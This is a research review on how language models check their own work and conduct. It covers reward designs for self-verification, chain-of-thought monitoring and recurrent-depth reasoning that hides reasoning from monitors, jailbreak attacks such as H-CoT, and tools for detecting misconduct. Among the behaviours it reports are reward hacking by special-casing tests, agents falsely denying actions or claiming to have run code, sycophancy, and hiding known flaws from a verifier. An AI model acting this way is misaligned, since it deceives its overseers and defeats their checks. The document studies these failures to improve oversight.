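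The findings about reflection are also compatible. A model may write "wait" more often when its answer is uncertain, which would make the word a useful sign of doubt for a reader even if the check that follows doesn't affect the answer. But a model can be wrong without being in doubt. Boppana and colleagues' probe was confident whenever the model's choice was settled, including when that choice was wrong, and a model that is confidently wrong gives a reader fewer signs of trouble.

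Anyone relying on written checks therefore needs to know how often they appear after errors and how often they change the result. To measure both, researchers could use Boppana and colleagues' probe to find passages where the model was uncertain. They could then alter the whole check in some copies of the response and let every copy finish. This method would also capture the later effects that Zhao, Sun and colleagues' score leaves out.

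### Reasoning that leaves no text

All these methods depend on the model writing out its reasoning. An ordinary language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it has to write something. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad, where the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back to take the next step. A model with recurrent depth can pass its activations through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can take more steps without recording them.

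The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (1 September 2026) reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra used an innovative technique that improved its performance but would reveal less of its "thinking". A TechCrunch article, reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), identifies the technique as recurrent depth and says Astra reportedly makes only limited use of it.

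Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence until monitoring the chain of thought became impossible. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt feared models would end up reasoning almost entirely in their activations. According to Hashim, Greenblatt said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

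OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving and using chain-of-thought monitoring was a core goal of the company's research. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that he also said OpenAI is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable.

Two months later, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which supports part of the critics' case and has Pachocki among its authors. The paper measures how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Better base models and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor,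 but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

The same changes would make self-checking harder to study. A model that can solve a problem without writing has less need to write out its checks, and one with more control over its text could more easily write a check that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. If it tries an answer, rejects it and finds another before writing the next token, the text contains no provisional answer for Kang and colleagues' method to find and no "wait" at which Zhang and colleagues could cut. Researchers could still train probes on the activations after each pass through the repeated layers, but for a closed model such as Astra, only OpenAI can give them access to those activations.

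## Rewarding accurate self-verification

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards right answers, and checking doesn't reliably develop as a side effect. Several groups have therefore started to reward the checking itself. SCoRe, an earlier method, rewarded a model for improving on its first attempt. In the newer methods, the model states whether its work is right, and its reward depends on whether that statement is true.

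### Learning to judge and learning to solve

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models in two ways. Both used GRPO for 1,000 steps on the same 17,000 or so competition problems. In the first, the model earned a reward for each right answer. In the second, the model also answered the problems, and a program marked its answers against the key, but right answers earned no reward. Instead, the model was shown a question with one of its own answers and was rewarded for correctly judging whether the answer was right.

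A model could do well at self-verification by always giving the more common verdict, so the researchers put equal numbers of right and wrong answers in every batch. They also dropped questions that the model got wrong on every attempt.

In the table, "solving" is the average accuracy on six mathematics tests. "Judging" is the percentage of correct verdicts on solutions written by another model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output.

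| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training a model to judge made it about as good at solving as training it to solve. Chen and colleagues argue that learning to solve did not make the models better at judging, but their results support this only for the two smaller models. The largest model improved at judging by 4.4 points when trained to solve and by 5.0 when trained to judge, so the asymmetry may be limited to small models.

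A good way to judge an answer is to work out the problem and compare results, so a reward for judging is partly a reward for solving, which helps explain why training to judge also improves solving. The comparison is also with a weak baseline, since training to solve evidently achieved little in a separate test of majority voting with the smallest model. On MATH-500, the untrained version scored 52.2%, the version trained to solve 54.2% and the version trained to judge 55.2%, though voting may hide some improvement in single attempts.

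The models trained to judge also wrote much shorter solutions. The largest model's solutions averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 after training to solve. Chen and colleagues think the model had learned to check only when something seemed wrong. But they don't give the length of the untrained model's solutions, and there is little reason to expect training that never rewards solutions to lengthen them.

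Alternating between training to solve problems and training to verify solutions gave the best average accuracy for the smallest and largest models, 2.5 and 1.4 points above training only to solve. These gains are modest given the extra computation. The models' verdicts on solutions improved more clearly, and did so at every model size.

### Approving one's own mistakes

*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao et al., 2026) starts from the observation that models trained only to answer correctly tend to approve their own wrong answers. Its comparison figures for Qwen2.5-7B after zero-RL, taken from earlier work, fit this description. Across five mathematics tests, 41.7% of the model's answers and 46.6% of its verdicts were correct, and these two scores would be equal if the model approved every answer.

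In FABSVer, the model writes its reasoning, its answer and a verdict on that answer in a single response. A right answer earns 1 if the verdict is right and 0.5 if the verdict is wrong. A wrong answer earns 0.25 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the average share of right verdicts rose to 73.7% and the share of right answers to 44.1%.

The average makes the verdicts look better than they are. The last column of this table shows the score from always giving whichever single verdict would score higher. Minerva is a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions.

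| Test | Right answers (%) | Right verdicts (%) | Best constant verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.4 | 88.3 | 77.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.0 | 70.1 | 59.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 53.1 | 76.9 | 53.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.8 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| Minerva | 35.4 | 47.5 | 64.6 |

On the first three tests, the model could clearly tell many of its right answers from its wrong ones. It would have been slightly more accurate on the AIME, and much more accurate on Minerva, if it had rejected every answer. Hit rates and false-alarm rates would show whether it could tell right answers from wrong ones at all on those two tests, but the paper reports only accuracy.

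The reward also favours approval. If an answer has probability q of being right, approving it earns q on average and rejecting it earns 0.5q + 0.25(1 − q), so approval earns more whenever q is above one third. Even a model that estimated q perfectly would therefore learn to approve some answers that are more likely wrong than right, those with q between one third and one half. Chen and colleagues' reward does not favour approval, because a correct verdict earns the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

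Pan and colleagues saw a related effect during training. At first the model approved nearly all of its answers, and its verdicts became more accurate only because more of those answers were correct. It started to identify its errors later, once its answers were improving more slowly and approval alone brought little further reward.

### A grader for proofs

Both methods need an answer key, which doesn't help with a proof because the reasoning itself is the result. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs and assess them without reference solutions.

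DeepSeek first needed a verifier, a model that grades proofs. To train it, DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, had one of its own models write the proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scored 0. In training, the verifier read a proof, listed any faults and gave a score s′. If the mathematicians' score was s, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, provided it followed the required format.

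A verifier could still earn the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the faults it listed didn't exist. DeepSeek therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's written analyses too, and used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a right score based on invented faults earned little or nothing. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the verifier was trained to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier, those ratings aren't independent evidence that the analyses improved.

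The third model, the generator, writes the proofs. When DeepSeek asked it to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. It could use the verifier's criticism, but it didn't assess its own work as rigorously as the verifier did.

### Why admitting a fault can pay

DeepSeek's remedy was to reward the generator for both the proof and the assessment:

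R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, written as s in the second line. s′ is the generator's score for its own proof, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the written assessment. The table shows the reward when that rating is 1, the maximum.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
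|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

If the generator can't fix a fatally flawed proof, it earns 0.24 for admitting the flaw and nothing for hiding it. It has no incentive to write bad proofs just to admit their flaws, because a good proof with an accurate assessment earns about four times as much. It earns the most by finding and repairing the flaw before finishing. The balance between approval and rejection is also better than in FABSVer. If a proof can only be perfect or fatally flawed, the generator earns more by giving the verdict that is more likely to be true.

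DeepSeek included the verifier's grading criteria in the generator's prompt. It also told the generator that disclosing an unresolved fault is acceptable, and that the worst response is a wrong solution presented as correct.

This reward measures honesty by agreement with the verifier, so it encourages the generator to report a flaw only when the verifier also finds it. Suppose the verifier misses a fatal flaw that the generator has found, and scores the proof 1. The generator then earns at most 0.76 if it reports the flaw, but can earn 1 if it doesn't.

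### Labelling harder proofs automatically

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples that were slow for people to grade. DeepSeek automated this work in three steps:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times independently.
2. Where an analysis reports faults, the meta-verifier assesses it several times, and the analysis counts as valid if a majority of those assessments agree.
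3. If enough valid analyses support the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score. If no valid analysis reports a fault, it gets a 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to mathematicians.

The method relies on the observations that making more attempts raises the chance that at least one finds a real flaw, and that confirming a specific fault is easier than finding it. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figures.

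Running the verifier repeatedly doesn't help if it misses a flaw every time. The proof then gets a score of 1, and the next version of the verifier learns to approve proofs like it. The generator starts each round of training as a copy of the verifier, so the two probably miss many of the same flaws.

### Competition results

DeepSeek tested the final generator on three competitions and had mathematicians grade its best proofs. The generator solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it also earned partial credit for a fifth. Both results would have earned a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90.

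These results took an extensive search. For each problem, a single model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before the first revision. The same model then revised the best proofs using the criticisms from these checks, and repeated the process until one proof passed all 64 checks or it reached the limit of 16 rounds.

According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs that fully solved a problem passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its attempt. Mathematicians did the final grading, so this is encouraging evidence of accurate self-verification. But the model fully solved all but four of the 24 problems, so it had few failures to recognise. Shao and colleagues also don't compare the model with one rewarded only for its proofs, so we can't tell how much the reward for self-assessment contributed.

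In another experiment, the model revised its proofs of 31 problems proposed for the 2024 Olympiad until it gave a proof a perfect score or had made eight attempts. Proof quality rose with more attempts, and the proofs it rated highest were better than average. DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and the generator had been trained to score well with it, so this is weaker evidence than the competition grades.

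### When the outside judgement is wrong

All these models check themselves when in use, but their training depended on an outside standard. Chen et al. and Pan et al. used answer keys. DeepSeek had mathematicians grade the first proofs and the verifier's analyses, spot-check the automatic labels, and mark the competition entries.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that rejects a proof if any of several checks finds a flaw, using 1,000 human-graded olympiad-level solutions. With a single check, GPT-5-mini rejected about 66% of the flawed proofs and 8% of the correct ones. When it checked the whole proof and then progressively smaller parts, these rates rose to 82% and 15%. The rates treat the human grades as correct, though human graders also miss errors.

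The researchers then looked at apparent false alarms, where a model rejected a proof that graders had marked as correct. Of 20 such cases from GPT-5, nine involved critical errors that the graders had overlooked, nine involved minor errors, and only two were unfounded. For Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 were unfounded. A reward based on the human grades would have correctly penalised most of Qwen's objections, but it would also have penalised GPT-5 for finding the nine critical errors.

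The same study helps explain why DeepSeek required proofs to pass every check. Majority voting among repeated checks barely improved error detection. If a subtle flaw shows up in 30% of checks, a majority vote will usually miss it, but at least one of eight independent checks will catch it 94% of the time. A false alarm rate of 5% per check also grows to 34% over eight checks, so requiring every check to pass is practical only for a model that rarely objects to correct work.

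### Paying for good reflection

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, rewarded the quality of the reflective passages in a chain of thought. They first had models criticise their own solutions, then fine-tuned them on the criticisms that reached the right conclusion according to the answer key. Next they used reinforcement learning, with a language model such as GPT-4o scoring the reflection from 0 to 10. The judge had to give 2 or less if the reflection confirmed a wrong step or objected to a right one. Higher scores required a specific criticism, a working correction or an independent check of the result.

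A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output averaged 58.5% on four tests. Its average rose to 61.7% after further fine-tuning and to 65.1% after reinforcement learning. In an experiment with a smaller model, rewarding only answers or only reflection left accuracy on the 2024 AIME at about 42–44%, while rewarding both raised it to a peak of nearly 49%.

The measure of reflection is less convincing. It is the share of reflection markers that appear in responses with a correct answer, and it rose from 0.38 to 0.54. Even a pointless "wait" counts as effective if the answer is correct, so the share tends to rise whenever accuracy does.

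In a better test, the model reviewed another model's answers to the 30 AIME problems, of which 23.3% were right. Before training, its review lowered the score to 20.0%. After training, it corrected nine answers and made one right answer wrong, which raised the score to 50.0%. That is a large improvement, but the trained model scores higher, at 63.1%, when it solves the problems itself. It may have corrected the answers mainly by solving the problems again.

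Relying on a judge like GPT-4o is also risky, because it is far worse at AIME problems than the models whose reflections it would judge. A judge that can't solve a problem may reward reflection that only sounds rigorous, and models can learn to exploit this. DeepSeek avoided neural judges for this reason when it trained R1.

### Paying for doubt

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids that risk by rewarding the model's doubt only when it is correct. The model reasoned to a draft answer, stated whether the draft was reliable, and then gave a final answer or replied "I don't know". The reflection earned +1 if its verdict on the draft was right according to the answer key and −1 if it was wrong.

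During training, the model attempted each question 16 times, and the reward for saying "I don't know" depended on its other attempts. Abstaining earned a bonus if every answer was wrong and a penalty if any was right. The aim was to distinguish questions the model can't answer from those it only sometimes gets wrong.

The table shows what each part contributed for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics set. All figures are percentages.

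| Reward | Wrong drafts approved | Questions answered | Right, of those answered | Right, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and format only | 28.0 | 99.8 | 84.8 | 84.6 |
| With reward for reflection | 19.0 | 100.0 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| With reward for abstaining | 20.0 | 93.5 | 90.2 | 84.3 |
| With both | 11.0 | 93.8 | 90.6 | 85.0 |

Every version of the model answered almost the same number of questions correctly. Training with both rewards made the model much better at indicating which answers to doubt, which is what a reviewer with limited time needs. Although it was trained only on GSM8K, it also approved fewer wrong drafts on competition mathematics and two sets of general-knowledge questions.

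More reflection made the model too cautious. With three rounds of reflection and correction, it approved only 6% of its wrong drafts, but its overall accuracy fell from 85.0% to 77.9%.

The abstention rule also encourages some guessing. If each attempt at a question has a 5% chance of success, a group of 16 attempts has a 56% chance of containing at least one correct answer, in which case abstaining is penalized. The model therefore learns to abstain only when it has almost no chance of being right, and to answer other questions even when it will probably be wrong. On MATH-500 it answered 83.5% of the questions, and 39% of those answers were wrong.

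### The 722 manuscripts

Frontier models now work on problems that have no answer key and few qualified graders. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI presented a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Eight months later, the company released far more mathematics than a small group of experts could quickly review.

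On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Less than 24 hours later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported.

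The model's training isn't public, so we can't use the release to test any of the rewards described above. But the release shows that a model capable of research mathematics and whatever checks OpenAI ran before publication can both miss errors. Errors came to light in three of the 722 manuscripts (about 0.4%) within a day, and others may contain errors that hadn't been found by then. To estimate the error rate, mathematicians would have to examine a random sample of the manuscripts in full.

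The amount of verification varied by result. OpenAI warned in its release notes that some results without a formal, computer-checkable proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

### A proof checker is not a second opinion

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check them. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, axioms and earlier results. For example, it would reject a step with a sign error that broke the argument.

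Lean's checker applies the same rules to a proof whoever wrote it, so it can't miss an error because of a mistaken belief about the problem, as a model rereading its own proof can. The model that found an argument can therefore also write the formal proof. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an August 2026 release in which people used a version of OpenAI's model Astra to turn the model's arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a formal proof of each result. Quartz (2026) reported that the code contained no uses of "sorry", the word that marks a step as unproved in Lean.

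Lean can't check whether the formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant. A definition that is slightly too narrow, or a set of assumptions that nothing satisfies, can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually much shorter than the proof. The accompanying manuscript is a separate text, so it can also contain mistakes that the formal version doesn't.

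Some systems combine a model's judgement with exact tools. In *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model checks a final answer against the conditions of the problem and then checks the reasoning step by step, using programs for algebra and calculation. A program can prove that a number satisfies an equation, but the model chooses the equation and decides whether the solution passes, so a misreading of the problem can still go unnoticed.

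Formal proof has required a lot of compute. Huang, Tang and colleagues cite a system that needed an average of hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens per Putnam problem, and they argue that informal checking will be good enough for most purposes. OpenAI's August release shows that a leading company can now formalise research results, but some of the company's October results still came without formal proofs.

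For those results, an accurate self-assessment could help mathematicians decide what to read first. The formalised results make it possible to test whether the model's assessments are accurate enough for this. OpenAI could have the model grade each manuscript before anyone formalises it, then compare the grades of arguments that Lean accepted with those of arguments that turned out to contain a real gap.

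## Self-checking of conduct

A model can check whether it has behaved as it should, as well as whether its answer is right. Suppose a coding agent makes a failing test pass by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected output. The test now passes, so only a check of conduct would find the problem.

Checking conduct is harder than checking mathematics. Rewards for checking mathematics rely on answer keys or graded proofs, which usually have no equivalent for conduct. The model may also gain by misreporting, because training that rewards passing a test also rewards hiding how the model passed it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done.

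### Reasoning from written rules

*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models to consult safety rules in their chains of thought. Earlier methods, such as Constitutional AI, used written rules only to produce training data, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment also teaches the model the text of the rules.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gives this model requests with the relevant rules, and the model writes chains of thought that refer to those rules. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the responses so that OpenAI can filter them. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so the model must learn to recall the rules unaided. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement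 learning, using the second model to provide the reward, so people don't have to write or label answers at any stage.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks o1 how to take payments for a pornographic website so that the police can't trace them. The user encodes the request by replacing each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and tells o1 to answer without printing the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, notes that running such a site may be legal, and identifies avoiding the police as the problem. It then writes "But wait" and returns to the user's instruction to complete the request. It concludes that doing so would break the rule against helping people commit crimes, and refuses.

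OpenAI reported that o1 refused harmful requests more reliably than its earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones. It compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but these models differ from o1 in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning about rules.

The check in this example also applies to the request, before the model has written an answer. A model could learn to recognise suspicious requests without being able to tell whether its own answers are harmful.

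### Judging an answer against the rules

*Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this gap in three models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. Each model answered requests written to trick it into giving harmful information. Safety-trained versions of the same model were then given a list of safety rules and judged whether each answer was safe.

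The table gives F1 scores for these judgements as percentages. STAR-1 is the training method most like OpenAI's, because it fine-tunes a model on examples that reason about safety rules. The next column is for models trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for safe answers. SInternal is the researchers' own method.

| Model size | Random guessing | No safety training | STAR-1 | Reinforcement learning | SInternal |
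|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 62.4 | 48.4 | 32.2 | 54.7 | 85.9 |
| 8 billion | 63.8 | 71.6 | 59.3 | 64.7 | 89.0 |
| 14 billion | 60.4 | 71.1 | 53.9 | 73.4 | 89.3 |

STAR-1 made all three models worse at judging answers, leaving them below random guessing. Reinforcement learning helped two of them slightly and harmed the third. Yet both methods made the models' own answers much safer. These are small open models, so OpenAI's may not have the same weakness, but the results show that a model can learn to give safe answers without learning to recognise unsafe ones.

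SInternal trains a model only to judge its own answers, not to give safe ones. The model answered each request eight times, and Claude Sonnet 4 explained whether each answer broke the rules and gave a verdict. For harmful requests, the researchers kept one safe and one unsafe answer to the same request. This produced about 6,000 examples, from which the model learned to reproduce Claude's explanations and verdicts.

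The F1 scores are high partly because Claude also supplied the verdicts that counted as correct, so a model that had only learned Claude's standards would score well. The effect on the models' own answers is better evidence, because a different model, Llama Guard 3, judged those. The next table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model. H-CoT and Trotter are attacks designed for reasoning models. H-CoT supplies text imitating the reasoning of a model that has already decided to comply.

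| Attack | No safety training | STAR-1 | SInternal | Reinforcement learning | SInternal, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 41.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fortress | 52.6 | 28.2 | 19.2 | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 44.4 | 18.4 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| H-CoT | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 96.0 | 62.0 |
| Trotter | 54.0 | 49.0 | 33.3 | 30.8 | 21.7 |

The model clearly answered differently after learning to judge answers. The Fortress result is more informative than the WildJailbreak result because WildJailbreak also supplied training requests. The share of harmless requests the model fully answered rose from 95.6% to 98.0%, so it did not become safer by refusing everything. Directly rewarding safe answers still worked better than SInternal on every attack except H-CoT, and combining the two was best or equal best on all five attacks.

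The written explanations were essential. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model on verdicts alone, Fortress attacks succeeded 46.8% of the time, not far below the rate with no safety training. Models also resisted attacks better when they learned from judgements of their own answers. When the researchers swapped the two smaller models' training examples, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose by six percentage points for both.

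Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to more self-checking. They used GPT-4o to find where the 14-billion-parameter model's chains of thought, produced under attack, considered whether its own response would be safe. The share of chains with such a check rose from 16.0% to 50.4%, and 99.2% of the responses with a check were safe. But more frequent visible checks explain only part of the gain, because responses without one also improved. The published figures imply that about 17% of those were safe before training and 58% afterwards. If the only change had been more frequent checks, the model's overall safety rate would have risen from 30.4% to just under 60%, but it reached 78.8%.

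### A report rewarded only for honesty

Another model can usually recognise a harmful answer by reading it, but a shortcut is harder to recognise because the final output may look correct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) announced a method, developed by Manas Joglekar and colleagues, that trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut.

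The model first completes its task, then writes a confession. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't change the reward for the task. Suppose the agent that special-cased a test earns 1 point for passing it. If a single reward covered the whole response, the agent might lose that point by admitting the trick. With separate rewards, it keeps the point and earns more for confessing. Willison (2026) quotes Joglekar and three colleagues, who compare this to an anonymous tip line where culprits can collect a reward for turning themselves in and still keep the proceeds.

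This reward does not discourage the shortcut itself. OpenAI hopes that confessions will help people monitor deployed models and improve training. Using them in training could undermine the method, because if developers penalise a behaviour whenever the model confesses to it, the model again has a reason not to confess.

A judge model has to decide whether a confession is honest. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI argued that verifying one admitted fault is easier than finding every fault in an answer. For example, an agent that names the line of code where it special-cased the test gives the judge something specific to check. This advantage disappears when the model reports that nothing went wrong, because the judge then has to search the whole response for faults, which confessions were meant to avoid. If the judge misses a fault, a false denial earns the same reward as a true one.

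The main weakness OpenAI found was that models were less likely to confess to breaking an instruction when they had done so out of confusion than when they had done so intentionally. For example, a model that miscounts the words in a sentence will mistakenly report that it kept to the word limit. Honest mistakes like this are the kind that self-checking was mainly meant to catch. OpenAI described confessions as an early proof of concept.

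### An observer that shares the assistant's weights

A confession comes from the assistant whose conduct is in question. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) assigns the report to a separate role, the observer. A conversation with a language model is one long text in which markers show whose turn it is, normally the system's, the user's or the assistant's. The researchers added one marker for questions about the assistant and another for the observer's replies. The same network writes the assistant's turns and the observer's, so the observer can use the activations that produced the assistant's response. The questions and replies stay out of the assistant's context, so they can't influence what it does next.

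In one conversation, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code. It repeated the claim when the user asked about it, but the observer reported that the claim was false.

The researchers built the observer into Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba. They began by fine-tuning it on two kinds of question, with about 25,000 examples of each:

- The first kind asks what the assistant will do. The observer reads a user's request and answers a question such as how the reply will begin. To write these questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 read five of the assistant's actual replies and chose answers that fitted at least four of them.
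- The second kind asks about something the assistant has done. The researchers instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as speaking like a pirate, then removed that instruction from the text. The observer had to answer questions about the response without having seen the instruction.

They then used reinforcement learning on harder questions that the observer could reason about before answering. In some, it had to choose what the assistant would do from several options based on other models' responses. In others, it had to predict how often the assistant would show a certain behaviour if the user's request were different. If the observer predicts a rate of p and the actual rate is y, its reward is

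1 − (p − y)²

If the behaviour appears in 20% of responses, a prediction of 30% scores 0.99 and a prediction of 80% scores 0.64. The researchers can find the correct answers to these questions by running the assistant again and counting how often the behaviour appears.

During both stages, the researchers also trained the assistant to keep responding as it had originally. Its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following changed little overall.

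### How well the observer detects misconduct

The researchers tested the observer on five types of behaviour that did not appear in its training:

- Sycophancy (1,500 cases): the assistant changes a moral judgement to match the user's.
- Lying under pressure (146 cases): it gives a different answer to a chemistry or biology question when the user mentions a harmful purpose.
- Reward hacking (40 cases): it tries to pass a programming test without solving the problem.
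- False claims about itself (400 cases): it claims to be human or to have run code that it never ran.
- Value leakage (262 cases): its numerical estimates shift when something irrelevant, such as a donation to a good cause, depends on them.

The table gives each method's AUROC averaged over the five tests. As with the probes for correctness, guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
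| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same type of training, but the assistant answers in its own role | 0.877 |
| Assistant fine-tuned on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| Outside model (GLM-5.3) reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle, trained to describe the model's activations | 0.796 |
| Untrained Qwen reads the transcript as if it were someone else's | 0.793 |
| Untrained assistant answers a follow-up question | 0.776 |
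| Outside model (Inkling-Small) with the observer's training data | 0.684 |
| Outside model (Nemotron 3 Super) with the observer's training data | 0.647 |

Training made much more difference than the change of role. Without training, Qwen did only slightly better when it read the transcript as someone else's than when it answered for itself. With training, the separate role added 0.03. The difference without training is much smaller than the blind spot for planted errors, where models corrected far more mistakes in a user's message than in their own responses.

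The observer's lead over honesty training depends partly on the prompt. Adding a prompt that told the honesty-trained assistant to disclose its real intentions raised its mean score to 0.884. It then matched or slightly beat the observer on three of the five tests, and nearly all of the remaining gap came from value leakage, where it scored 0.767 and the observer scored 0.890. The value leakage questions ask how the assistant's estimates would change if the request were different, which is close to what the observer practised in training.

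The small test sets leave room for chance. The reward-hacking test has 20 cases with cheating and 20 without, which makes 400 pairs of one case from each group. The observer's score of 0.985 means it ranked about six of those pairs the wrong way. The honesty-trained assistant, with its special prompt, got about 14 wrong. That difference of eight pairs could come from one or two unusual cases.

A detector with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. The researchers found only 73 lies under pressure among 4,056 clear cases. They paired these with 73 honest answers to test the observer, which scored 0.814. A detector with that score might catch three quarters of the lies and wrongly flag a quarter of the honest answers. Across all 4,056 cases, it would flag about 55 lies and 1,000 honest answers, so only about one flag in twenty would be correct.

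The observer also did worse when it reasoned before answering. The scores in the table come from the probabilities it gave to each possible answer when it had to answer immediately. Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the length of the observer's reasoning and raised its score in reasoning mode from 0.719 to 0.823. That is about the same as GLM-5.3 with reasoning (0.822), but well below the 0.907 the observer scored when answering immediately. The researchers suspect the answer format, because in reasoning mode they used a percentage that the model wrote down, which is a coarser measure than its probabilities. They could test this by using answer probabilities to score the observer both with and without reasoning. So far, there is no evidence that written reflection made the observer a better judge of the assistant's conduct.

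All of these results come from one model with 27 billion parameters. The assistant did not reason before it acted, so the researchers couldn't compare the observer with a monitor that reads the chain of thought. They also scored only the observer's choices between fixed answers, so the accuracy of its longer explanations is unknown.

### Privileged access

The researchers interpret the low scores of Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that outsiders lack. Both models are larger than Qwen and trained on the same examples, so the observer's advantage can't come from the examples alone.

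But these two models also did poorly where no privileged access was necessary. On false claims about being human or running code, they scored between 0.52 and 0.63, close to guessing. These claims appear openly in the transcript, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on them without any special training. The most likely explanation is that the training transferred poorly to the outside models, which would mean the gap between 0.907 and 0.684 exaggerates the effect of privileged access. Their scores before training would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't give them. Its appendix gives Inkling-Small a mean of at most 0.663, slightly below the figure in the main text.

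The tests on sycophancy are stronger evidence. In one case, a user asks whether they were wrong not to tip when collecting food. The assistant answered "No" in 14 of 15 attempts when the user gave no opinion, but "Yes" in four out of five when the user said they thought they were wrong. The response is a single word, so a reader can't tell from it that the user's opinion had an influence. The observer scored 0.863 on such cases, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.697 on a smaller set of them.

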